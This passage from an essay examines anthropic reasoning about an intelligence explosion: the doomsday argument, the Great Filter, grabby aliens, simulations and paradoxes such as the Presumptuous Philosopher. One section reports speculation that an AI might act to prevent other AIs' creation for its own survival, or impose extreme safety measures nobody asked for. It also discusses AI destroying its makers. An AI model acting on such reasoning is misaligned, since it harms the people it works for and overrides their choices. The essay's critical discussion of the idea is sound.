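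He also wrote that the evidence for the superintelligence view consisted of informal arguments, generally without data or trends. That is less true in 2026, now that METR and others have measured AI speeding up AI research. But these measurements cover only the pace of progress and can't show that anyone's values would become permanent.

The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees mainly about the prior. He was replying to MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which compared centuries instead of people and suggested a prior of one in a million or one in 100,000. Ord argues that the prior should be lower for later centuries, because once extinction or a permanent fixing of values has happened, it can't happen again.

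He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has some unknown but constant chance of happening in each period, and every value of that chance is equally likely at first, then after n periods without the event the probability that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000 for the next century. Ord prefers to measure history by the number of lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the probability rises to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with a slightly different starting assumption. Ordinary evidence could easily raise that above 10 per cent. He also thinks MacAskill's prior proves too much, since it seems to let us rule out extinction in the next century almost without examining the risks.

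MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for similar claims. Under the rule, the first person ever to live would be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether you start counting from the first humans, the first farmers or the first computers. Ord responded that he would use the rule only when the total number of people is very uncertain, or when an event prevents later ones of the same kind. Ord and MacAskill are also estimating different things, because a decisive event could happen this century without anyone now alive being able to affect it.

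The disagreement shrinks when we account for knowing that we are early. Suppose there will be a trillion trillion people, and the million most influential are all among the first 10¹¹. Someone who knows they are also among the first 10¹¹ then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top million. Even if you give only a 1 per cent probability to influence being concentrated so early, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, not one in a million trillion. So nearly all of the extreme improbability comes from assuming that influence is unrelated to date. MacAskill's post lists our early position as evidence that we are unusually influential, and he thinks it should raise the probability substantially, though not enough to make the claim likely. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both the argument from priors and MacAskill's second argument, that influence has been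 growing and will probably continue to grow. He also considers MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

### How an AI might reason about its own place

An advanced AI could ask the same questions about itself. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that uses SSA and counts only AIs as observers. It would be 95 per cent confident that the total number of AIs ever to exist will be less than 20 times the number so far. If the number keeps doubling, it will pass that limit after a little over four doublings, so the AI would expect the growth to end very soon. It would put the chance of the growth ending during each doubling at about 50 per cent. Counting humans as observers too would delay this conclusion only until AIs outnumber all the people who have ever lived.

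People can avoid the doomsday argument against an explosion by leaving machines out of their reference class. An AI would find it harder to justify leaving out other AIs, although an early system might decide that much more capable ones were a different kind of observer.

If the number of AIs doubles repeatedly and then growth stops for any reason, about 95 per cent of all AIs will have existed during the last four or so doublings. Those AIs will have been right to expect an end soon, and all earlier ones will have been wrong. This high success rate supports an early AI's expectation only if the AI can regard itself as a random pick from the whole series, which someone who uses SIA would deny.

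The essay is mainly about what the AI might do. An AI that wanted to survive might treat other AIs as using up a limited supply of observers and try to prevent their creation. One that wanted to protect people might impose extreme safety measures against a disaster for which it had no other evidence. The author multiplies eight guesses to get a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe from the first route, and warns that the figure could be off by orders of magnitude. The essay reports no case of an AI acting in either way. The idea of a limited supply is also a misunderstanding of SSA. The argument gives a reason to expect a small total number of observers, but it doesn't describe anything that other AIs could use up.

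The author also worries that an AI using SIA might become convinced that microbes are conscious, simply because there are so many of them, and put their welfare above ours. But this overlooks that conscious microbes, while multiplying the number of observers, would reduce the share of observers who are AIs by almost the same factor. An AI that knows it isn't a microbe should find that the two effects cancel, as they do for a person who knows their birth rank.

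## Adding aliens, filters and simulations to the count

SIA cancels the doomsday argument when every hypothesis contains exactly one humanity. If the hypotheses also differ in how many planets produce a civilisation like ours, SIA gives more weight to those with more such planets. Because we see no aliens, this can imply that civilisations at our stage have very poor prospects.

### The empty sky and the Great Filter

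If civilisations often arose and spread through space, some should have reached Earth before people evolved, or at least become visible to astronomers. In 1998 Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter could be early, if life or intelligence hardly ever evolves. It could be late, if nearly all civilisations at our stage die out or never spread through space.

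Let p be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread. The empty sky shows only that p × q is very small, which alone is not much reason to fear a late filter. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites a 2018 estimate by Sandberg and colleagues that our uncertainty about how often life begins covers more than 200 orders of magnitude. Someone that uncertain already thinks p may be tiny, and a tiny p would be enough to explain the empty sky.

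In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) argued that SIA changes this. The number of civilisations at our stage is proportional to p, so SIA favours a large p. But if p is large and we see no alien civilisations, q must be very small, which puts most of the filter ahead of us.

Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who starts with only 0.1 per cent credence in explanations of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a late filter would allow a million times as many civilisations at our stage as an early one. SIA then gives odds of late against early of

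(0.001 × 1,000,000) / (0.999 × 1) ≈ 1,001

The probability of a late filter rises from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. A factor of a million is small compared with 200 orders of magnitude, so the real effect could be far larger. Under SSA, with a reference class of people at our stage, the probability stays at 0.1 per cent.

Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that the argument would lead him to "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk, and that he was now far more eager to improve refuges. But a late filter need not kill anyone. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, for example, that space travel might be impossible, or that older civilisations might prevent newcomers from doing anything easy to detect. SIA favours these possibilities as strongly as it favours extinction, provided they allow just as many civilisations at our stage.

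One objection is that we know we are on Earth, and every hypothesis that includes us has just one Earth, so our existence can't favour any of them. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises this objection and then withdraws it, because the objection compares hypotheses that already assume we exist. In the example above, the Earth was a million times more likely to produce a civilisation if the filter is late. The update is the same whether we count civilisations across the universe or ask how likely the Earth was to produce us.

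A better objection is that we know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author at first accepted Grace's argument, argues that the argument fails in its original form for this reason. If civilisations became possible only recently, for instance, the sky might be empty because none of them has had time to spread across space. There could then be many civilisations like ours without most of them being doomed.

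Rejecting SIA doesn't remove the worry completely. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction, while the results for SSA depended partly on the parameters. SSA can reach the same conclusion through the ordinary doomsday argument if the reference class includes the people who would live after a civilisation spreads.

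### Why a spreading AI would make a poor filter

Bostrom has listed advanced AI among the possible Great Filters. An entry on the EA Forum credits Grace with first pointing out, in November 2010, that AI can't play this role if it destroys its makers and then spreads through space, using matter and energy as it goes. Such an AI should be as visible as any other spreading civilisation. If this happened often, we would see these AIs, or they would have used the Earth for something else.

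Grace combined this with SIA to argue that we should lower our credence in AI powerful enough to travel between stars. Under SIA, there are probably many civilisations at our stage, and the empty sky means hardly any of them produce machines that spread. If AI would make interstellar travel much easier, something probably stops most civilisations from building such AI.

The table extends the example above by dividing the 0.1 per cent for a late filter into two parts. The starting probabilities are only for illustration.

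| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Relative number of civilisations at our stage | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare, and their AI spreads | 99.9% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Civilisations are common, but something other than AI stops them from spreading | 0.09% | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Civilisations are common, but AI destroys them and doesn't spread | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10% |

SIA makes spreading AI about a thousand times less likely, but makes AI that destroys its makers and doesn't spread about a thousand times more likely. It doesn't change the odds between the last two rows, because both have the same number of civilisations. Grace's argument is therefore no reason to worry less about an AI that causes a fatal war or a collapse from which neither people nor machines recover. Garrett (2024) proposes a filter of this kind in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes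 advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* He suggests that AI typically ends technical civilisations within 200 years, before they are established on more than one planet.

I doubt that this fully explains an empty sky. With a million civilisations, Garrett's filter would have to stop almost every one, and any AI that outlived its makers would also have to stay at home. An AI that could defeat a whole civilisation could probably also launch a spacecraft. This problem doesn't arise if weaker AI helps people to destroy themselves, but then the machines might never have far exceeded human ability, in which case there was no intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

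Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strength of Grace's update also depends on what else could explain the filter. If nothing can travel between stars, for instance, the sky would be empty however many civilisations had an intelligence explosion, and SIA would give us no reason to doubt that we will have one too.

### Civilisations that are still on their way

Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson developed a model that takes time into account. They call civilisations "grabby" if they expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control. According to LessWrong's *Grabby Aliens*, the model explains why we appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, even though the average star will last more than five trillion years.

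The chance of completing n hard steps grows as tⁿ, where t is the time available. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is 100,000 times as likely to produce a civilisation. If planets around long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life, we should therefore expect most civilisations to appear long after ours. Grabby civilisations would prevent this by taking the space before latecomers can evolve, so any civilisation that evolves independently would have to do so early.

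In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) compared what different rules imply about such civilisations. He updated on the facts that we belong to an advanced civilisation, that it arrived late in the Earth's habitable period, and that we see no grabby civilisations. His prior resembled the one Sandberg and colleagues built from the scientific literature.

Under SIA, we should be almost certain that many grabby civilisations will appear in our future light cone, the region that light leaving the Earth now could reach. Under SSA, we should be about 85 per cent confident that there will be none. The SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, our early appearance needs no special explanation, but if we were certain that they can, SSA would also favour grabby civilisations. Brewer and colleagues, whose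 rule usually agrees with SSA, conclude that life around red dwarfs, the most common long-lived stars, may be rare. One suggestion in the discussion of Cook's work is that planets around small stars may also have less room and energy for evolution to work with. Cook expects that including this would weaken the case for aliens under SSA but hardly change it under SIA.

Cook also considered anthropic decision theory (ADT), Stuart Armstrong's method for choosing a policy without first assigning a probability to where one is. People with total values who follow ADT act as if there will be many grabby civilisations, which agrees with SIA. For people with average values, ADT agrees with SSA, although the prospect of trade with other civilisations could change this.

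The table shows two of the possible universes in Cook's work. Of the universes he drew at random, the one on the left fits our evidence best under both SIA and SSA. Someone using ADT with total values would bet on being in the universe on the right if their influence on the future were proportional to the resources that a civilisation from Earth would control.

| | Best fit for SIA and SSA | Bet under ADT with total values |
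|---|---|---|
| Hard steps, and average wait for each | 5 steps, 75 billion years | 8 steps, 23 billion years |
| Civilisations like ours that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Share of our future light cone that one from Earth would gain | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until we could see one | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

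The figures on the left imply about 280,000 civilisations like ours in each such volume, compared with about 170 on the right. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by more than 1,600 in favour of the left-hand universe. Under ADT with total values, the amount each civilisation could gain also matters. Multiplying the number of grabby civilisations by the share each would gain gives 7 on the left and about 46 on the right. SIA and ADT can therefore both favour a future with many grabby civilisations, but different versions of it.

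These are single examples from a wide range, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Under SSA, we are still more likely to be alone than to live in a universe like the one on the left, despite the good fit.

Cook attributes the 2.5 per cent to Grace's argument, but the effect is much milder than in the simple example with a million civilisations. On the left, grabby civilisations already control about 22 per cent of the universe. We don't see them because their light hasn't reached us, and the chance that it will in the next century is about 1 in 20 million. So a fair number of civilisations could be spreading without our seeing any of them. An AI that replaced its makers and expanded would also count as grabby, so we can't infer from the 2.5 per cent how many civilisations keep control of their machines.

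### When most people in our situation are simulated

So far, we have assumed that the old and mostly empty galaxy we see is the real one. Bostrom questioned this in his 2003 simulation argument. If computers can run conscious minds, an advanced civilisation could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that survive choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

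The reason is simple arithmetic. If a fraction f of civilisations at our stage go on to run simulations, and each of these simulates N civilisations like ours, the simulated share of all such civilisations is

fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations (the fraction f), and each of those simulates a million civilisations (the number N), then 99.9 per cent of all civilisations are simulated. Someone who doesn't use SIA can still doubt that they are in a simulation, because f or N might be close to zero, or because computer minds might not be conscious.

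SIA makes this doubt very hard to maintain, because it also favours hypotheses on which f and N are large. Suppose we add a fourth row to the table of filters, with a starting probability of one in a million. Civilisations are as rare in this row as in the first, and their AI spreads, but they also simulate 10¹² civilisations for each one that evolves.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | SIA without the fourth row | SIA with it |
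|---|---|---|---|
| Rare civilisations, spreading AI, no simulations | about 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Common civilisations that something other than AI stops | 0.09% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Common civilisations that non-spreading AI destroys | 0.01% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Rare civilisations, spreading AI, 10¹² simulations each | 0.0001% | not included | 99.9% |

The probability of a late filter has gone from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent and back to 0.1 per cent. This result assumes that the common civilisations run no simulations, though they might run some on their home planets. It also relies on an invented figure of 10¹², though a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could plausibly run more.

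This is the basis of Shulman and Bostrom's reply to Grace. They think simulations arguably make her update irrelevant. They also think SIA and the simulation hypothesis together favour AI, since advanced AI would make it easier to create vast simulated populations. Xu, whose post is based on interviews with Shulman, also concludes that simulations undercut the case for a late filter.

SIA still doesn't favour the highest possible number of evolved civilisations. Once they are common enough to use most of the resources suitable for computing, further ones add few simulations. So intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, as long as civilisations still use most of those resources. SIA also favours hypotheses on which the simulators have more computing power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if we give even a small probability to arbitrarily vast amounts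 of it, this possibility can dominate the calculation.

Cook found that SIA no longer implied doom for civilisations in general when he included simulations, but a reader answered that it still does for us, because we would almost certainly be in a simulation that won't last long. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, Grace's conclusion returns. The simulations in the table's last row no longer count, and the probability of a late filter is again 99.9 per cent. Cook agreed, but suggested distinguishing the end of a simulation from AI destroying an unsimulated Earth. Someone who would have more influence outside a simulation may therefore still have to plan for a late filter, even if they think they are very probably in one.

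### Why simulators might choose our century

In *Why Now?* (2012), Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, used simulations to explain why we might find ourselves just before an intelligence explosion. He found this position suspiciously special. He estimated, extremely conservatively in his view, that the period after the explosion should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the period before it.

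He speculated that superintelligences want to communicate with one another but find light too slow and physical travel wasteful. They could instead simulate other possible superintelligences and talk to the most interesting ones. To find them, a superintelligence would simulate a history up to the point where it produces a superintelligence, go back one step, change something and run it forward again. Then it would go back two steps, and so on. It would simulate the past that several histories share only once, so the simulations form a branching tree.

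Suppose each history splits in two at the end of each period. There is one civilisation in the first period, two in the second and 1,024 in the eleventh, just before the explosion. The tree contains 2,047 civilisation-periods, and about half of them are in the last period. If we are a random sample from the tree, we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves near the end.

That argument uses SSA. SIA counts only the civilisations in our situation, and we know roughly what stage of history we have reached. If our period is the eleventh, a tree that stops there has 1,024 civilisations like ours. A tree that keeps branching for five more periods also has 1,024, as does a set of 1,024 separate histories with no branching. SIA gives all three the same weight, so it doesn't show that we are near the end of a tree or in a tree at all.

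It can favour Tallinn's tree if we assume the simulators have a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose they can simulate 2,047 civilisation-periods. A tree that ends with our period would then have 1,024 civilisations like ours, separate histories of eleven periods would have about 186, and a tree in which ours is only the sixth period would have 32. The result therefore depends heavily on this assumption, which is awkward to combine with SIA because SIA favours simulators with more computing power.

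The speed of branching also matters. If the simulators start new branches every day, half of all simulated days are the last day before the explosion, and nearly all fall within the two weeks before it. If they branch once a century, the tree fits our position much better, but nothing in Tallinn's account determines the rate. He presented the idea as a hypothesis and advised people to keep acting as if the world were physical, partly because some copies of us may live in a physical universe.

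### Which conclusions reverse

The table shows how SIA's answers change as we add each possibility to the hypotheses.

| Claim | Empty sky | Expansion over time | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve | favoured | favoured | favoured, until civilisations use most of the resources for computing |
| Civilisations at our stage rarely spread | strongly favoured | favoured, but less extremely | no longer favoured, unless we assume that we are not in a simulation |
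| AI that can spread through space is feasible | disfavoured | less strongly disfavoured | favoured |
| We will spread through space ourselves | disfavoured | less strongly disfavoured | disfavoured if our simulation is likely to end soon |

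## Testing whether the answers are wrong

SIA's answers change when we add aliens or simulations to the hypotheses, and SSA's change with the reference class. We can't learn which rule is right by waiting to see what happens. If an explosion fills the galaxy with minds, someone who used SSA to predict a small future can still say they were unlucky to be born so early.

We therefore need another standard for calling such a probability wrong. A rule might be wrong because it misleads most of the people who adopt it, or because it leads them to accept losing bets. It might also make their confidence change in a direction they could have predicted. In ordinary reasoning, your confidence in a hypothesis H equals the average of what you expect to think after looking at some evidence E:

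P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If you already know that you will be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today.

There may also be no correct answer to test a rule against. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require any particular way of dividing your confidence among the places you might occupy in the world. If so, we should be cautious about using SSA to make strong claims about reality. The paper exempts everyday cases, such as predicting the speed of traffic by treating yourself as a random driver on the motorway. If its argument is right, a test in the disputed cases could show that a rule is harmful or inconsistent, but not that it is false.

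### How many early humans would be right

The two universes from the LessWrong discussion make a good first test. In both, AI replaces the same number of early humans. The AI is conscious only in the crowded universe, which ends up with 10³⁹ times as many observers as the quiet one.

Suppose a fair coin decides which universe exists, and this happens a thousand times. About half of the early humans will live in crowded universes. Under SSA, with the machines in the reference class, every one of them should still be almost certain that their universe is quiet. SIA gives a probability of 1/2, which matches the proportion.

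In God's Coin Toss, whether SIA or SSA does better depends on what we count. One reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* recommends SIA if you want most of your copies to be right, and SSA if you want them to be right in most branches of reality. But in the case considered here, every universe has the same number of early humans, so SSA gives the wrong answer for half of the humans and in half of the universes.

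SSA looks accurate if you sample by picking a universe at random, then picking one of its observers at random, and discarding the result unless that observer is human. In a quiet universe you always draw a human, but in a crowded one you do so only once in 10³⁹ attempts, so nearly all the humans in your sample will be from quiet universes. This procedure ignores almost all the humans in crowded universes, though they exist and have the same belief. It will persuade only someone who already thinks of themselves as a random draw from their universe.

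Bets give the same result. Suppose an outsider offers each human a bet that wins one cent if the AI isn't conscious and loses $1,000 if it is. Anyone who is confident at 10³⁹ to 1 that the AI isn't conscious should accept, but these humans would lose about $500 each on average. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) finds that neither bets nor long-run frequencies clearly settle the Sleeping Beauty problem. The difficulty there is that Beauty bets twice as often when the coin lands tails. Here each universe has the same number of bettors, so the result counts more heavily against SSA. Someone who uses SSA can still reply that there is only one universe and no long run.

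### Adam's plan to catch a deer

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom tests SSA on the first two people, Adam and Eve. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise nobody else will ever live. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because the chance of being one of the first two people is one in a billion if there are going to be two billion people, but 1 if there are only ever two. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, a probability of pregnancy of 1/2 therefore falls to about one in a billion, and no amount of medical knowledge would make much difference.

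In another version, Lazy Adam, the couple can have a child whenever they choose. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. If no deer comes, there will be two billion people and Adam's early position will be a one-in-a-billion coincidence. Under SSA, the odds in favour of a deer are

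(1/10,000) / (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 100,000

Adam should be 99.999 per cent confident that he will get his dinner. He would have to be ready to have about 10⁴⁰ descendants to repeat the trick on ten mornings. In a third version, Eve uses the same kind of resolution to "choose" the top card of a pack that Adam has already shuffled, so she seems able to affect the past.

Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam or Eve any such power. A falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it, and Adam's resolution is likewise only evidence, for him, that a deer will come. To work out what would have happened, we imagine a world with the same laws and history up to the moment of his decision. The deer in that world would be where they were anyway, so almost certainly none would have come. We know this partly because we are Adam's descendants. Adam doesn't know that we will exist, so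 on this account he is rational but mistaken.

This answers the charge of magic well, but Adam still has the strange belief. Bostrom replies that any rule about probability will mislead some people in unusual positions. When the prisoners in his dungeon bet that their cells are blue, 10 per cent of them lose, and nobody thinks that makes the rule wrong. The comparison doesn't help much, because the number of prisoners is fixed. If many Adams tried the deer plan in separate worlds, 9,999 out of 10,000 would go hungry. SSA does better overall only if we also count their descendants, who already know that they aren't Adam. Bostrom accepts that Adam's case is harder to judge than the dungeon.

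His Quantum Joe example shows the same conflict with a known physical chance. Joe is alone in the universe, and his quantum device has a 10 per cent chance of printing a zero. If it prints anything else, a machine will make 10,000 clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9 per cent confident of a zero, even if he knows quantum physics perfectly. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, we should match our confidence to known chances unless we have information that the chances don't reflect. Bostrom argues that Joe has such information, since he knows his own place among observers. That removes the formal contradiction, but Joe's place is evidence about what the device will print only if we assume SSA.

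### A developer who can create minds

In UN++, Bostrom's next version, a civilisation could really attempt the trick. In 2100, an all-powerful world government expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. It resolves that for each burst that occurs, it will settle enough of space to multiply the number of humans who ever live by a huge factor. Under SSA, it can then be confident that the bursts won't happen.

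An AI developer might need only computers. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a solar storm will damage its data centres. If it does nothing, 2 × 10¹¹ people will ever live. It makes a binding plan to create 10²⁰ conscious machine minds if the storm comes, and none otherwise. If everyone in the company uses SSA and includes the machines in the reference class, their odds for the storm become

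(0.9 × 1/10²⁰) / (0.1 × 1/(2 × 10¹¹)) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸

The probability of a storm has fallen from 90 per cent to about 1 in 56 million, though the plan can't affect the Sun. An outsider who isn't in the reference class but knows the same physical facts should still expect the storm.

This extreme result requires near-perfect confidence in the plan. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the developer will fail to create the minds, the probability of a storm falls only to about 8 per cent. SSA also makes it almost certain that, if the storm does come, the plan will fail. A developer who seriously tried the trick would therefore mostly learn to distrust its own plan. Bostrom similarly argues about UN++ that, under SSA, we should consider it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be able to carry out such a scheme, because either the coincidences would have to happen or we would have to be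 among the first few of an enormous number of people.

Ćirković has suggested that this kind of doubt makes the examples less troubling. Bostrom thinks more realistic numbers only make the strangeness harder to see. The 8 per cent figure supports Bostrom, because an announcement about software should not make a solar storm any less likely.

### What observer-moments can repair

Bostrom finds the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe "deeply counterintuitive", although he thinks someone could accept it. He avoids it in *Observation Selection Theory* by applying the rule to observer-moments and letting the reference class vary. Once Adam knows that he is one of the first two people, he may use a class that contains only observer-moments with that knowledge. All of them have his evidence whether or not a deer comes, so the probability of a deer coming stays at 1 in 10,000. The developer could likewise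 leave the machines out of its class, and would then still expect the storm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this repair also prevents reasonable inferences. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates a million people either way. If it lands heads, they all get red jackets. If it lands tails, one person gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. If you see that your jacket is red, you should be almost certain that the coin landed heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom himself rejects the narrowest class for this sort of reason.

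To avoid both problems, we would have to use a narrow reference class for Adam and a wider one for the jackets. Bostrom allows the class to depend on context, and *Observation Selection Theory Applied* proposes that an argument is more rigorous when it depends less on which class we choose. By that standard, the inference about the background radiation is more rigorous than Adam's. The standard is a sensible guide to which uses of SSA to trust, but it doesn't tell us which class is correct when people use SSA to argue against an intelligence explosion.

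### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids all of Adam's strange beliefs, since there is exactly one Adam whether or not the deer comes. But in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković think that SIA has an equally bad consequence. In their thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a fundamental theory of the universe to two that seem equally good. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

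Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories really started out equally likely. But he suggests that they might not, because a theory may be less plausible the larger the universe it describes. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. You still wouldn't pay if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promise grows.

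Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer simple theories, not small amounts of matter, and that most cosmologists are comfortable with an enormous universe. They also change the example so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the crowded theory and loses when an experiment favors the other one. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, but the philosopher still thinks the crowded theory is a million times more likely and accepts another bet.

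SIA looks foolish in the story partly because the philosopher is made to lose the bet. If each theory were true in half of a large set of universes, almost all the philosophers who made this bet would win, because almost all of them would live in crowded universes. But the bettors would lose in half of the universes. Counting bettors and counting universes give different results here, unlike in the example of the early humans, so the lost bets don't show that SIA is wrong.

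Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, considers this a bad result but gives several reasons to accept it anyway. One is that nobody should be completely certain of SIA. Suppose the philosopher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that SIA is wrong and the theories are equally likely. The probability of the less crowded theory is then about 0.5 per cent rather than one in a trillion. The philosopher would still accept the first bet. After losing that bet, the philosopher would be more than 99.9 per cent confident of the less crowded theory and would refuse the second.

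Carlsmith mainly replies that SSA can be just as presumptuous. Two theories might both put the Earth at the centre of a huge sphere, where all the other observers can tell that they aren't at the centre. If one sphere has a trillion times as many observers as the other, SIA favours neither theory, because each contains only one Earth. SSA favours the smaller sphere by a trillion to one if the other observers are in the reference class. Carlsmith thinks SSA is worse overall, since it can also make people nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone has tossed it, or lead them to expect that a plan to create people will stop a rolling boulder. He compares the Presumptuous Philosopher to an unwelcome conclusion in ethics that may be worth accepting because every way of avoiding it is worse.

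These are good reasons to prefer SIA to SSA, but not to accept either. Brewer and colleagues raise much the same objection to Neal's rule with their example of Alice in her cell.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* suggests something closer to an empirical test. SIA favours a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the lack of any sign of aliens, so the paper infers that a supporter of SIA has to assume something suppresses observers. But SIA counts only observers who share our evidence, which includes seeing no aliens. As long as such observers would exist somewhere, that evidence changes which crowded universes SIA favours but can't refute SIA.

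### Infinitely many observers

SIA has a more serious problem with infinity. If there is any chance that you live in a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you do, and no later evidence can reverse this unless it rules out such worlds completely.

SIA also can't compare two infinite worlds. Carlsmith imagines that God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and that he presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If each press created a million copies, SIA would favour tails by 2 to 1, but here the total is infinite either way. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* describes a similar difficulty in rejecting the hypothesis that you are a brain formed by a random fluctuation in nearly empty space. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many such brains with your exact experience, and infinitely many people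 on planets with it too.

The problem can occur even if every world is finite. One reader of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* points out that the populations of possible universes can grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For example, suppose the first hypothesis has probability 1/2 and 4 observers like you, the second has probability 1/4 and 16, and in general the kth has probability 1/2ᵏ and 4ᵏ observers. SIA gives the kth hypothesis a weight of

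(1/2ᵏ) × 4ᵏ = 2ᵏ

The weights add up to infinity, so we can't rescale them into probabilities that total 1.

Carlsmith replies that calculations of expected value and total welfare break down in similar ways, yet people still find them useful. He adds that SSA has the opposite problem of making you certain that the world is finite, because once you know that you belong to some finite group, your share of an infinite population is zero. The difficulty is therefore less specific to SIA, but it is still a fault. SIA gives a definite answer in the Presumptuous Philosopher case, even if most people dislike it, but with infinite populations it either gives no answer or rules out finite worlds that may be good scientific hypotheses.

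### Winning a lottery by copying yourself

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what you should expect if your mind is a computer program that can be copied. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and pause your program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a billion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds and then merges them into one. If it loses, only one copy of you wakes up. When you wake, before you look at the result, how likely should you think it is that you won?

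| Time | Versions of you if you won | Versions of you if you lost | Odds of having won under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the draw | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| during the ten seconds | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| after the merger | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

You know before the draw that you will wake up 99.9 per cent confident that you won, and that you will lose that confidence ten seconds later if you still haven't checked the result.

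Yudkowsky considers several ways to respond, none of which he likes. You could accept that copying really does let you steer your own future towards winning, in a way that nobody else can detect. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. Yudkowsky objects that this breaks the rules of probability. If you have won after five seconds, you will certainly still have won after fifteen. With these numbers, the chance of having won after fifteen seconds should therefore be

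0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

and not one in a million.

You could also deny that there's a fact about which future person will be *you*. Yudkowsky resists this because it seems to imply that a selfish person could jump off a cliff and leave someone else to hit the ground. Or you could deny that extra copies add any experience. This is consistent with Neal's rule as long as the copies are exactly alike. But the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene and erase the difference before merging them, which would bring the problem back.

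Yudkowsky notes that the problem never arises in quantum mechanics. The total weight stays the same when a quantum process splits into branches and when those branches merge. Nobody has shown how a similar rule could apply to copies on computers.

Bostrom's answer is less strange than it looks. The rule that Yudkowsky uses assumes that each person at five seconds becomes one person at fifteen seconds. Here, a billion people become one. A reader's comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma* treats the merger as the destruction of all but one of the copies. If each winning copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the survivor, the odds of having won, for someone who comes through the merger, are

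1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is the original chance. The answer is different if the copies never merge. Another comment suggests using the prize money to keep them all running for good, in which case SIA stays at 1,000 to 1.

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* proposes testing what you expect by asking which trades you would make beforehand. Its author wouldn't give up one chocolate bar now so that a single copy could have two after a win, and he concludes that the trick doesn't make him expect to win. With the numbers used here, that trade would produce only two millionths of a bar on average, but if every copy got two bars, the average would be 2,000. Whether the trade is good depends on how much you care about each copy, so the test measures your values as well as your expectations.

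### When a predictable change is an error

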